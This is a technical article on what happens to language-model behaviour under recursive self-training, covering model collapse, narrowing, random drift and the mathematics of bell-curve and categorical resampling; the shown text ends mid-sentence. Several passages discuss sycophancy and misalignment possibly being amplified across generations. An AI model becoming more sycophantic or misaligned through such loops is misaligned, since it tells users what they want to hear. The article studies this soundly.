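# Narrowing and drift: what happens to a model's behaviour when it is trained on its own outputs

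## Self-training loops and the ways a behaviour can change in them

A self-training loop is a procedure in which each model in a series learns wholly or partly from outputs of the model before it. Researchers study such loops in image generators and, increasingly, in language models. A language model is a program that writes text by estimating which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, picking one, and repeating. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the text in a training set. People wrote nearly all the training text for early language models, but in a self-training loop some or all of it comes from models.

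Some loops are unplanned. Models write a growing share of the web, and developers train later models on text collected from it. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an industry crawl of 900,000 English pages first found in April 2025, in which a detector flagged 74.2% as containing some AI-generated text. Other loops are deliberate, because a model's own outputs are cheaper than human-written examples. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and places 340 in a category where a model generates its own training data, rewards or teaching signal. It calls this the closest thing the field has to an industrial standard.

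Both kinds of loop raise a worry about behaviour. If a model is slightly sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear, its outputs will reflect that tendency. The next model, trained on those outputs, might be more sycophantic, and the one after that more still. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ask almost the same question in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*: does the tendency grow with each round of training? The strong form of the worry is that behaviour drifts without limit. To judge that claim, we need to know what happens inside a loop and which kinds of change it can produce.

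### One generation, step by step

One round of the loop is called a generation. It begins with a model and a set of prompts, such as questions or the opening words of documents. The model produces an output for each prompt, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. The experimenter may then discard some outputs. The next model is trained on the rest, alone or mixed with older text, and produces the outputs for the following round.

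*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple single round of self-training. The researchers let a model write one solution to each of roughly 10,000 programming problems and drop only empty answers and one-line stubs, without checking whether the code works. They then fine-tune the same model on the remaining solutions. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of text. Liu and Han run a more elaborate loop for five generations. Eight small models continue short prompts cut from human text, Liu and Han mix the continuations into a pool of 2,100 texts, and every model trains on the whole pool.

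A round of self-training can change the model even when nothing is filtered and no change is intended. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) describes two sources of error. The main one is that a sample is finite. If a model gives a certain answer once in 10,000 times, a sample of 1,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of not containing it, and the next model then has no example of it to learn from. The other is that the next model may fit the data imperfectly. It may be unable to represent the distribution its training set came from, or may assign probability to outputs which that distribution excludes.

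### The choices that define a loop

Two experiments on "training a model on its own outputs" can differ in nearly everything that determines the result, which depends mostly on four choices.

The first concerns old data. Under replacement, each generation trains only on the newest outputs. Under accumulation, it trains on everything gathered so far, including the original human text. If each generation adds a batch as large as the original, human text makes up half the training set after one round and a tenth after nine. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, add a compromise in which all the data stay available but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size, since a developer's computing budget may not grow as fast as the pile of text. There are other mixtures. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*,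 compare four, among them one that swaps out a tenth of the data set in each generation and one that keeps everything while adding nine parts generated text to one part fresh real data. A formula from Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, covers the simplest mixtures:

$$D_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,D_0 + \lambda_t\,p_t$$

Here $D_0$ is the distribution of human data, $p_t$ is the distribution of the current model's outputs, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of generated text in round $t$. Setting $\lambda_t$ to 1 in every round gives pure replacement.

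Self-training loops also differ in the weights from which each generation starts. In restarted training, every generation begins from the same initial model, so only text passes from one generation to the next. In continued training, each generation begins from the previous generation's final weights. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, run both versions to separate the effect of the regenerated text from that of accumulated weight updates. They point out that under continued training, discarded data still influence the model through its weights. Replacing the data therefore removes less of their influence if the weights are not restarted too. Briesch and colleagues train every generation from scratch instead of restarting from a trained model.

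Even closely related methods differ in whether each iteration starts again from the original model or continues training the latest one. STaR, short for "self-taught reasoner", fine-tunes a model on those of its own worked solutions that reached the right answer. According to *AdaSTaR* (2025), the original method resets the model in each iteration, while most later work built on it carries the weights forward. According to *Beyond Human Data* (2023), ReST continues from the last iteration's model, while ReST-EM always goes back to the base model. This choice affects drift because a restarted model has to learn any change in behaviour afresh from the training text, whereas with continued training, shifts too small to notice in any one batch of text can add up in the weights.

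Then there is the way of sampling. Software can draw tokens with exactly the probabilities that the model assigns, or it can first distort those probabilities. The usual control is a number called temperature, $T$, which turns each probability $p_i$ into

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at $T=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the odds are 4 to 1, and a temperature of 0.5 raises them to 16 to 1. If the next model learns those odds perfectly and the experimenter samples from it at the same temperature, they become 256 to 1. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, reaches the limit of this process in one step. The term "sharpened sampling" covers all these settings. (Huang and Block (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*,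 use "sharpening" differently, for training that shifts probability towards the outputs that a model rates highly when it acts as its own checker.) Truncation is a separate control that forbids all but the most likely tokens, and it can be combined with a temperature that has the opposite effect. One setting that Zhang and colleagues tried allows only the top ten tokens but uses a temperature of 2, which brings the odds among those ten closer to even.

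The last choice is selection, or which outputs to keep for the training set. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a loop in which a model writes small programs and only those that pass an automatic check become training examples. Chen and colleagues rank the possible checks from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, software tests, judgements by other models, and the model's own confidence. A filter can favour a trait that nobody meant to select for. For example, if raters look for helpful answers and find agreeable ones more helpful, agreeable answers will be over-represented in the next training set.

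A loop can also contain this kind of push without discarding any outputs. In one procedure that Roe and colleagues study, training rewards the model for preferring the latest model's answers to the initial model's, which reinforces whatever distinguishes the two. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a loop in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes an extra cue or some feedback, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing that extra text. The updated student then becomes the next teacher, so any effect of the cue on the teacher's answers could be steadily trained into the weights.

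### Three ways a score can change

Researchers track a behaviour through a loop by giving each output a behavioural score, which is a number for one trait, such as political lean or sycophancy. Roe and colleagues, for instance, have a second language model rate every response from 1 to 100 for the trait under study. A model's answers differ from prompt to prompt and from one sample to the next, so its scores form a distribution with a centre and a spread. Many papers report only the average, but much of what a loop does to a behaviour doesn't show up there.

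In a hypothetical example, a judge scores a model's answers for agreeableness, from 0 for contradicting everything the user says to 100 for endorsing all of it. Before the loop begins, the scores form a bell curve centred on 50 with a spread (standard deviation) of 15, so about two thirds of the answers fall between 35 and 65.

In the first case, called contraction, the spread falls from 15 to 5 over the generations while the centre stays at 50. The answers become less varied, but the average does not change, and the typical answer is as agreeable as before. At the start, roughly one answer in 44 scored above 80. With a spread of 5, about one in a billion would, if the curve keeps its shape. The disappearance of such rare or extreme outputs is called tail loss, and it is the part of contraction that a user who needed an unusually blunt or gentle answer would notice.

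Now suppose the experimenter runs the loop twice from the same starting model, changing only the random draws, and the centre ends at 40 in one run and 60 in the other. This is displacement with no preferred direction, or undirected wandering. Each generation's sample happened to be slightly more or slightly less agreeable than the model that produced it, the next model was trained to match that sample, and nothing in the loop moved the centre back. Averaging the two runs gives 50 and hides the movement, but a developer who ran the loop once and released the result would release a model at 40 or 60.

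In the third case, called directed drift, the centre rises to 80 in every run because something in the loop pushes it up, perhaps a filter that favours agreeable answers and adds five points per generation for six generations. You can't distinguish directed drift from wandering with a single run, because either could leave the centre well above 50. Two runs that move in the same direction are weak evidence of a push, since they would do so half the time without one. Ten runs would all move in the same direction without a push only about once in 500 tries.

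The three changes can occur together. A filter may raise the centre of the scores while narrowing their spread, and a model may wander as it loses variety. Papers often use "amplification" to mean a rise in a trait's score over generations. Roe and colleagues count a run as amplifying if the average score in the fourth cycle or later is at least 15 points above the starting model's. This criterion detects a rise but does not identify its cause. A steady push can cause a rise, and so can contraction if the scores that disappear are mostly low.

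### The several meanings of "model collapse"

Most of the literature on these loops uses the term "model collapse", which covers more than one of the changes just described. Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term, distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which it blends separate clusters of the data and ends up with a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with very small variance. Later authors added other meanings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 publications by hand and found eight definitions in use, some of which conflict. Several of the definitions refer to a model's loss on real data, which measures how badly the model predicts or reproduces that data.

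| Meaning of "model collapse" in the list by Schaeffer and colleagues | Nearest equivalent for a behavioural score |
|---|---|
| Loss on real data rises catastrophically | Any change, if large enough |
| Loss on real data rises at all | Any change |
| Loss on real data grows without bound | Displacement or contraction, depending on the loss |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | Contraction |
| Additional training data bring a different gain than before | None |
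| Whole clusters of real data vanish or merge | Contraction, displacement or both |
| The tail of the real data vanishes | Tail loss |
| Outputs appear that the real data would never contain | Displacement or a wider spread |

The third row causes the most trouble for anyone studying drift. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate it with a loop that repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one. The expected squared distance from the original curve grows without bound. This growth comes entirely from the centre, which wanders at random, though a reader could easily attribute it to the tails vanishing as the spread shrinks to zero. With a different loss, narrowing can cause the divergence instead. The loss for language models is usually based on the probability they assign to real text, and a model that has narrowed to a single answer assigns zero probability to all the others.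 Its loss is then infinite even if its centre has not moved. A diverging loss therefore does not, without more detail, show that any behaviour has drifted.

Kazdan and colleagues report the same confusion over definitions and adopt a literal one, in which performance must deteriorate until the model is useless. Much narrowing would not count as collapse under that definition. The choice of definition alone can decide a dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues describe two research groups who disagreed about whether the same graph, in which error rose and then levelled off, showed collapse. One group counted any increase in error as collapse, while the other counted only an increase without end. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to definitions based on averages over many runs because developers of large models care about the outcome of a single run. Under its own definition,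 collapse occurs if the fitted model almost surely ends up some distance from the truth, which again does not distinguish narrowing from movement.

Newer work has not settled what "model collapse" means. Xie and Hu's review uses the term for both declining performance and the loss of rare patterns, and names accumulated distribution drift as the cause. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes shrinking variance as central to collapse, then says under the same heading that original data prevents "unbounded drift of the mean and variance".

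Mixing these processes together is a problem for the claim that behaviour drifts without limit, because they end differently. Contraction stops when the spread, which might fall from 15 to 5 and then to 0, leaves every answer with the same score. Narrowing also reduces undirected wandering, because when samples hardly differ from one another, sampling error can hardly shift the next model's centre. A steady push has no built-in end point. Depending on its cause, it may fade, meet a counterforce, or carry the score to the top of the scale. An experiment in which agreeableness scores bunch ever more tightly around 50 is therefore good evidence of contraction, but it gives no reason to expect a later model to score 80.

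## Mathematical models: fitting a bell curve to its own samples

The simplest self-training loop that both narrows and wanders uses a bell curve (a normal distribution) instead of a language model. It draws some numbers from the curve, fits a new bell curve to them, and repeats. The mean (its centre) and the standard deviation (its spread) describe a bell curve completely, so a little algebra shows how each changes. One of the best-known theorems on model collapse is about this loop, and it is easy to misread as a proof that behaviour drifts without limit.

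### The recursion

Suppose that the behavioural scores of a model's outputs follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In each generation we draw $n$ independent scores $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and throw away everything older, which is the replacement rule. The next model's bell curve takes its mean $M_{k+1}$ and variance $S_{k+1}^2$ (the square of its standard deviation) from that sample:

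$$M_{k+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} X_i, \qquad S_{k+1}^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i} (X_i - M_{k+1})^2$$

Scores in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects for this, making the variance estimate right on average, or unbiased.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write the whole loop as two lines of standard sampling theory, starting from $M_0=\mu$ and $S_0=\sigma$:

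$$M_{k+1} \sim N\!\left(M_k, \frac{S_k^2}{n}\right), \qquad S_{k+1}^2 = S_k^2 \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

The symbol $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is a chi-squared random variable, the sum of the squares of $n-1$ independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average is $n-1$, so the fraction averages 1. In each generation, the centre therefore moves by a random step and the variance is multiplied by a random factor close to 1. With $n=100$, the step is typically a tenth of the current spread, and the factor usually lies between 0.86 and 1.14.

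Larger samples make both changes smaller but don't remove them. Shumailov and colleagues drew ten million samples from a bell curve centred on 0 and still got an estimated mean of about 0.00025.

### Why the spread vanishes

The random factors are independent and average 1, so the expected variance after any number of generations is still $\sigma^2$. But Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

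A coin-tossing example shows how both can be true. Suppose each toss multiplies the variance by 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, an average factor of 1. One head and one tail together multiply the variance by 0.75, so ten of each leave less than 6% of it. The average factor over all possible runs is still 1, because a run of twenty heads multiplies the variance by more than 3,000, which offsets many runs that shrink it to almost nothing.

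The proof uses logarithms. The logarithm of $S_k^2$ is a sum of $k$ independent terms, one for each factor. Although the factors average 1, their logarithms average slightly less than 0, about $-1/(n-1)$, because a fall of a given size changes the logarithm more than a rise of the same size. By the law of large numbers, the sum falls towards minus infinity at a steady rate, so the variance shrinks exponentially.

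With $n=100$, the median run keeps 36% of its original variance after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000. The expected variance is $\sigma^2$ at both points. By generation 1,000, only about one run in 80 has a larger variance than it started with, and those runs contribute about 99% of the expected variance.

### Why the centre comes to rest

The mean's steps have a standard deviation of $S_k/\sqrt{n}$, so they shrink along with the spread. Their variance shrinks exponentially, which is fast enough for the variances to have a finite sum, so the mean settles. Shrinking alone would not guarantee this. If the $k$-th step had a typical size of $1/\sqrt{k}$, the variances would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, and the mean would never settle.

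Suresh and colleagues conclude that the mean of every run converges to a finite value. They plot 25 runs with 100 samples per generation, all starting from the same bell curve. In every run the standard deviation falls toward zero, but the means level off at different values. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, details the summation argument and extends the result to any number of dimensions, which would cover a model scored for several traits at once.

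The centre stops wherever its accumulated steps have taken it by the time the spread collapses, because under replacement no original data remain to pull it back towards $\mu$.

### How far the centre moves under three rules for the spread

The distance travelled depends on how the loop treats the spread. Each step of the mean averages zero whatever happened before it, so the steps are uncorrelated and their expected squares simply add up:

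$$\mathbb{E}\left[(M_k-\mu)^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\mathbb{E}\left[S_j^2\right]$$

Suppose first that something restores the spread to $\sigma$ in every generation, so that only the mean changes. Every term in the sum is then $\sigma^2$, and the expected squared displacement is $k\sigma^2/n$, which grows without limit. With $n=100$, the root-mean-square displacement (the square root of that expectation) is $\sigma$ after 100 generations and $10\sigma$ after 10,000. Each individual run also eventually passes any given distance from its starting point, although it keeps crossing that point along the way.

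With the unbiased variance estimate, the expected value of $S_j^2$ is also $\sigma^2$ in every generation, so the formula again gives $k\sigma^2/n$, which grows without limit. But the mean now settles in every run. The expectation keeps growing because in rare runs the variance becomes huge before it collapses. The probability that a run's variance ever reaches $x$ times its starting value is at most $1/x$, and close to that when $n$ is large. A run that gets there takes steps whose squares are about $x$ times larger than at the start, so it adds roughly $x\sigma^2$ to its squared displacement. The rarity of such runs offsets their larger movement, so runs that peak near 2, 4 or 8 times the original variance, and so on, each contribute a similar amount to the expectation. A longer loop gives time for higher peaks.

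Given a run's sequence of spreads, the value where its mean settles follows a bell curve around $\mu$ whose variance is the sum of all the $S_k^2/n$. For large $n$, that sum is distributed approximately like $\sigma^2$ divided by an exponential random variable with mean 1. Across many runs, the final means therefore follow $\sigma$ times Student's $t$ distribution with two degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. Half the runs settle within $0.82\sigma$ of $\mu$, about 18% end up more than $2\sigma$ away, and about 1% end up more than $10\sigma$ away.

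The remaining rule divides by $n$ when estimating the variance. This is what maximum-likelihood fitting does, and language models too learn by raising the likelihood of their training text. The random factor now averages $1-1/n$, so the expected variance declines:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_k^2] = \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(M_k-\mu)^2\right] = \sigma^2\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

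However long the loop runs, the centre's expected squared displacement never exceeds $\sigma^2$, so its root-mean-square displacement is at most one initial standard deviation. This limit doesn't depend on $n$. Larger samples make each step smaller, but they also preserve the spread for longer, so the centre takes more steps before it stops.

With $n=100$, the expected variance after 100 generations is $0.99^{100}\sigma^2$, or about $0.37\sigma^2$. The expected squared displacement is $0.63\sigma^2$, so the root-mean-square displacement is about $0.80\sigma$. In the earlier agreeableness example, where the initial standard deviation was 15, that is 12 points. A few wide runs raise the average variance, so typical runs are narrower. The median run has only $0.13\sigma^2$ left, which in the same example is a standard deviation of about 5.5 points.

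The two expectations add up to $\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n$ makes the fitted curve match the sample's average squared distance from any fixed point, including $\mu$, so on average the variance that the outputs lose reappears as displacement of the centre. Pooling the outputs of many runs would therefore hide the narrowing, because the pooled variance would stay at $\sigma^2$ in every generation even when each model's outputs had become nearly identical. With the unbiased estimate, the pooled variance would rise. Shumailov and colleagues calculate it as $\sigma^2(1+k/n)$ and note that it gives no information about any one model's mean and variance.

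| | Spread held at σ | Unbiased estimate | Divide-by-n estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected variance after k generations | σ² | σ² | σ²(1 − 1/n)^k |
| Expected squared displacement after k generations | kσ²/n | kσ²/n | σ²[1 − (1 − 1/n)^k] |
| Root-mean-square displacement, n = 100, k = 100 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 0.80σ |
| Root-mean-square displacement, n = 100, k = 10,000 | 10σ | 10σ | 1.00σ |
| Long-run course of a single run | Wanders without limit | Settles | Settles |
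| Distance within which half the runs settle, large n | None | 0.82σ | 0.52σ |

In this model, the centre therefore stops wandering because the outputs narrow. If a loop kept its outputs varied without anchoring their centre, the centre would wander for longer than in a loop that let them narrow.

### A theorem about divergence, and what diverges

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about the version with the unbiased estimate. The original data may come from any distribution, as long as the sample has some variance. Each later generation is a bell curve, in one or more dimensions, fitted to a fixed-size sample from the previous generation. As the number of generations grows, the variance goes to zero almost surely, and the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original distribution goes to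 infinity.

The Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For two bell curves in one dimension, its square has a simple form:

$$W_2^2 = (M_k-\mu)^2 + (S_k-\sigma)^2$$

In this loop, the expected spread term of the distance never exceeds $2\sigma^2$, so the growth in distance in the example from Schaeffer and colleagues comes entirely from the centre.

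Shumailov and colleagues write that the fitted model comes to "diverge arbitrarily far from the original one", but their theorem concerns an average over all possible chains of models. Ott proves that in almost every chain the Wasserstein distance itself converges to a finite value. He takes this to mean that collapse does not occur if it is defined as ever-growing distance from the original, although the variance still collapses. His result describes a single chain, which is what matters to a developer.

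The case for unlimited drift is even weaker for a behavioural score with a minimum and a maximum. The theorem is correct for bell curves on an unbounded line, but the expectation diverges only because some runs reach an arbitrarily large spread. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation cannot exceed 50 and the centre cannot move more than 100 points, so the expectation stays finite.

### How many generations it takes

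Suresh and colleagues also put a limit on how long the narrowing can take. For samples of at least three and any threshold $\epsilon$, they show that

$$\Pr(S_k > \epsilon) \le \frac{\sigma}{\epsilon}\, e^{-k/(4n-1)}$$

The proof uses the standard deviation because its expected value falls by a fraction of about $1/(4n)$ per generation, while the expected variance stays constant. The standard deviation is never negative, so once its average is small, it can rarely be large, which gives the bound. The same bound holds when the variance is estimated by dividing by $n$.

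With $n=100$, the formula guarantees that at least 95% of runs will have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,100 generations. In fact, 95% of runs reach that point after about 1,300 generations, and the median run does so after about 450, or 230 with the divide-by-$n$ estimate. Suresh and colleagues leave the gap between their bound and the exact time as an open problem. They summarise their result as the standard deviation falling to zero in roughly $n$ generations. This is the right order of magnitude, but after $n$ generations the median run with the unbiased estimate still has about 60% of its original standard deviation.

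In experiments on language models, sampling error of this kind causes very slow drift. Over ten generations with 1,000 independent outputs each, the root-mean-square displacement of the centre would be about $0.1\sigma$, and the typical spread would shrink by at most 1%. If $\sigma$ is 15 points, the centre would typically move 1.5 points, a tenth of the 15-point rise that Roe and colleagues use as the threshold for amplification. A loop would drift faster if it were trained on very few outputs, or on many near-copies, which add few independent samples. Otherwise, a large change within a few generations needs some other cause.

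Sharpened sampling is one such cause of narrowing, and it can act much faster than sampling error. The temperature formula, applied to a whole bell curve, multiplies the variance by $T$. At a temperature of 0.9, ten generations cut the expected variance to 35% of its original value, whatever the sample size. With 1,000 outputs per generation, sampling error alone would take about 1,000 generations to do the same in the median run. Sharpening also leaves the mean less time to drift before the curve narrows, so its root-mean-square displacement would level off at about $0.1\sigma$. Software applies temperature to tokens rather than to finished answers, so the variance of a real score may not shrink in this proportion.

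### Movement and narrowing as shares of the damage

*Context Collapse* and the theorem of Shumailov and colleagues both measure distance with the Wasserstein metric, which gives more weight to movement of the centre than to narrowing. In the early generations, while $k$ is much smaller than $n$, Shumailov and colleagues find an expected squared distance of about $\tfrac{3}{2}\sigma^2 k/n$. Two thirds of that comes from the shift in the centre and one third from the change in spread.

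The damage divides differently when it is measured as lost information. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, reports that drift in the estimated mean and contraction in the estimated variance contribute equally to the total loss, and that degradation is twice as fast when the variance has to be estimated as when it is known.

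The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the information lost when one distribution stands in for another, shows where both results come from in the early generations. For a bell curve that has changed only slightly, it is approximately

$$\frac{(M_k-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{(S_k^2-\sigma^2)^2}{4\sigma^4}$$

After one generation, the squared error averages $\sigma^2/n$ in the mean and about $2\sigma^4/n$ in the variance, so each term comes to about $1/(2n)$. If the variance is known, only the first term remains, and the loss is half as large. As long as the changes are small, each further generation adds about the same amount. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) finds the same linear growth in a broader setting when each generation discards old data. It also finds that keeping all the data holds the expected divergence below $\pi^2/6$ times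 its first-generation value.

The ICML paper calls variance contraction a "silent killer" because it can proceed without an obvious shift in the distribution. Its finding about the mean supports the worry about behaviour less than the word "drift" suggests, because the mean in the bell-curve model wanders at random. The mean and the variance account for equal shares of the lost information, but the mean's movement can still be small. After ten generations of 1,000 outputs each, both shares are about 0.005, and the mean has typically moved by a tenth of a standard deviation.

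The paper also proves that no estimator can do fundamentally better than this rate, so a better way of fitting the curve would not solve the problem, but outside data can. *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Borkar, 2025) shows that the long-run outcome is different if an external source contributes samples, however few.

### What a bell curve leaves out

A language model is trained to predict text, not to fit a curve to its behavioural scores, which change as a by-product. Some of the bell curve's behaviour still carries over, since Kazdan and colleagues found that replacement also causes collapse in fine-tuned language models. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, later generations wrote more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, as expected from contraction. But they also produced a longer tail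 of sequences that the original would never have written, which could not happen with a bell curve that only narrowed around its centre.

The conclusion that every run settles also depends on perfect fitting. In the recursion, all the randomness comes from sampling, and it disappears once the outputs are identical. Shumailov and colleagues consider a more general model in which fitting adds its own error to the mean. Even if these errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the sampling error, they add their variance to the expected squared distance. If training adds noise of a fixed size, for instance from random starting weights or the order of the examples, the centre can keep moving after the spread has gone. The model would then give nearly the same kind of answer to everything, but that kind of answer would change from one generation to the next.

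A bell curve also has only one peak, while a model's answers may fall into separate groups, such as flat refusals and full compliance. Suresh and colleagues study an equal mixture of two bell curves placed symmetrically around zero. Using an approximation to maximum-likelihood fitting, they prove that the spread within each peak vanishes at much the same rate as before. But their formula fixes each peak's weight at one half, so it cannot show one group of answers displacing the other.

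The bell-curve model has no preferred direction, which is its most important omission for the claim about behaviour. Given the current mean, the next mean is equally likely to be higher or lower, and the average displacement over many runs is zero. The model is therefore a poor explanation for a trait that rises in nearly every run.

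## Mathematical models: rare behaviours and behaviours that come in categories

A bell curve suits a trait that every output has to some degree, but many behaviours are either present or absent, such as refusing a request. Others fall into a few classes, such as answering "yes", "no" or "it depends". For both kinds, the quantity to model is the share of outputs in each category. This changes the mathematics of drift in two ways: a behaviour can vanish completely, and narrowing can move the average.

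### A behaviour that is present or absent

Suppose that a share $P_{k-1}$ of a model's outputs show some behaviour. We draw $n$ outputs, and the next model reproduces the rate in that sample exactly. The number of outputs with the behaviour then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin:

$$nP_k \sim \text{Binomial}(n, P_{k-1})$$

The rate takes a random step in each generation, and the steps average zero, so the expected rate stays at its starting value, $p$. But once the rate reaches 0 or 1, it stays there. If no output in the sample shows the behaviour, no later model can learn it, and if every output shows it, no later model can learn anything else. Suresh and colleagues point out that every run eventually reaches 0 or 1, because there is always some chance of getting there from any rate in between.

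The chance of each ending follows from the constant average. If a share $q$ of runs end at 1 and the rest at 0, the average final rate is $q$. That average must still equal $p$, so $q=p$. The behaviour therefore takes over with probability $p$ and disappears with probability $1-p$.

A behaviour that starts in 2% of outputs eventually vanishes in 98% of runs and ends up in every output in the other 2% of runs. The average rate across all runs stays at 2% in every generation.

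Any single run therefore looks like a trend, though there is none on average. Repeating the run helps less than it did with the bell curve, where up and down were equally likely. If a behaviour starts at 2% and nothing pushes it either way, there is an 82% chance that it will disappear in every one of ten runs. It would take about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one takeover. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and infer a push towards takeover, because someone who tracks 100 separate behaviours, each starting at 2%, should expect about two to take over eventually, and those two will attract attention.

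### How long a rare behaviour lasts

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derive a simple approximation for the chance that a rare behaviour has vanished by generation $k$:

$$\Pr(P_k = 0) \approx e^{-2np/k}$$

The formula depends on the sample size and the rate only through $np$, the expected number of copies in the first sample. Suresh and colleagues likewise find that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. A behaviour with a single copy in that data has a more than 80% chance of disappearing within ten generations, while one with 20 copies has only a 2% or 3% chance.

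A behaviour that appears in 2% of outputs has 20 copies in a sample of 1,000. Half the runs lose it by about generation 58, and two thirds by generation 100. The average over all runs is still 2%, so the remaining third must show the behaviour in about 6% of outputs on average, and someone who looked only at those runs would see it triple. Complete takeovers are much slower, and a standard approximation from population genetics gives an average of about 2,000 generations for the runs in which one occurs.

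Over the ten or so generations of a typical experiment, the rate would usually move about 1.4 percentage points away from 2%. Sampling error could plausibly double the rate to 4%, but it would almost never raise it to 50%.

Benati and colleagues checked their theory by training a small neural network to predict sequences with 30 possible states, then retraining it on its own predictions. In 100 runs with 100,000 samples per generation, the first state disappeared after 311 generations on average, and the spread of extinction times closely matched the theory's prediction. They leave tests on large language models to future work. Suresh and colleagues came a little closer to real text by testing n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. With a million generated tokens per generation, their formula tracked the number of distinct items that survived.

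### Several categories, and genetic drift

When outputs fall into more than two categories, a convenient measure of variety is the probability that two outputs drawn at random belong to different ones. If the categories have shares $q_i$, this is

$$V = 1-\sum_i q_i^2$$

Now draw two outputs from the next model. Under perfect copying, this amounts to picking two items, with replacement, from its training sample of $N$. With probability $1/N$ both picks land on the same item and must match. Otherwise they are two independent outputs of the old model, which differ with probability $V$. Hence

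$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{next}}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)V$$

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) uses this equation to distinguish loss of variety from improvement. The loop has no built-in tendency towards any category, yet it ends with only one, chosen at random. The expected variety shrinks at the same rate as the bell curve's expected variance when the variance is estimated by dividing by $n$. With 1,000 outputs per generation, expected variety halves in about 690 generations.

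Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove that each category's probability of becoming the only one left equals its starting share. They also show that the average time until only one category remains is at least of order $n$ and at most of order $n^2$, and their simulations suggest it is close to order $n$.

It is less clear what $n$ should be for a language model. In the model that Seddik and colleagues analyse, every context (the text before the next token) has its own table of probabilities, so $n$ counts only the samples for that context. Many self-training loops collect just one answer per prompt. A model that only memorised those answers would lose all its variety on each prompt in a single generation. Yet if there were 10,000 prompts and a behaviour appeared in 2% of answers, the model would then always show the behaviour on about 200 prompts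 and never on the others, so the overall rate would still be about 2%. Real models apply what they learn from one prompt to others, so they presumably fall between this extreme and a model with a single rate shared by all prompts.

Biologists know the same process as genetic drift, the random change in how common gene variants are in a finite population. In their standard model, the Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of the one before. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that resampling a model's outputs matches this process exactly, and compares it to rare surnames dying out in small villages with nothing selecting against them. "Drift" in this biological sense means random change with no preferred direction, not a steady shift in one direction.

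Trained networks do not copy their samples perfectly. When Gilestro ran several through such a loop, an image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than the Wright–Fisher model predicts. Two sequence generators gave some probability to items that were not in their training data, and lost variety more slowly. With this kind of smoothing, a model can still occasionally produce a behaviour that was missing from its training sample, so the behaviour can return. Restarting training from the initial weights probably protects language models in a similar way, since those weights already contain the behaviour.

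### How much the tail is worth

Real text has many rare categories. Word frequencies, for instance, roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the share of the $i$-th most common word is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta$ above 1. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) use this pattern to work out how much harm losing the tail does. In a sample of $n$ outputs, the item of rank $i$ appears about $n\,i^{-\beta}$ times, so most items beyond rank $k \approx n^{1/\beta}$ never appear. Truncated sampling also cuts the tail, at a point that depends on the sampling setting.

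They then take a very simple learner, which answers correctly on every item it has seen and fails on the rest. If it trains on $m$ outputs from a model whose tail ends at rank $k$, its error rate scales as

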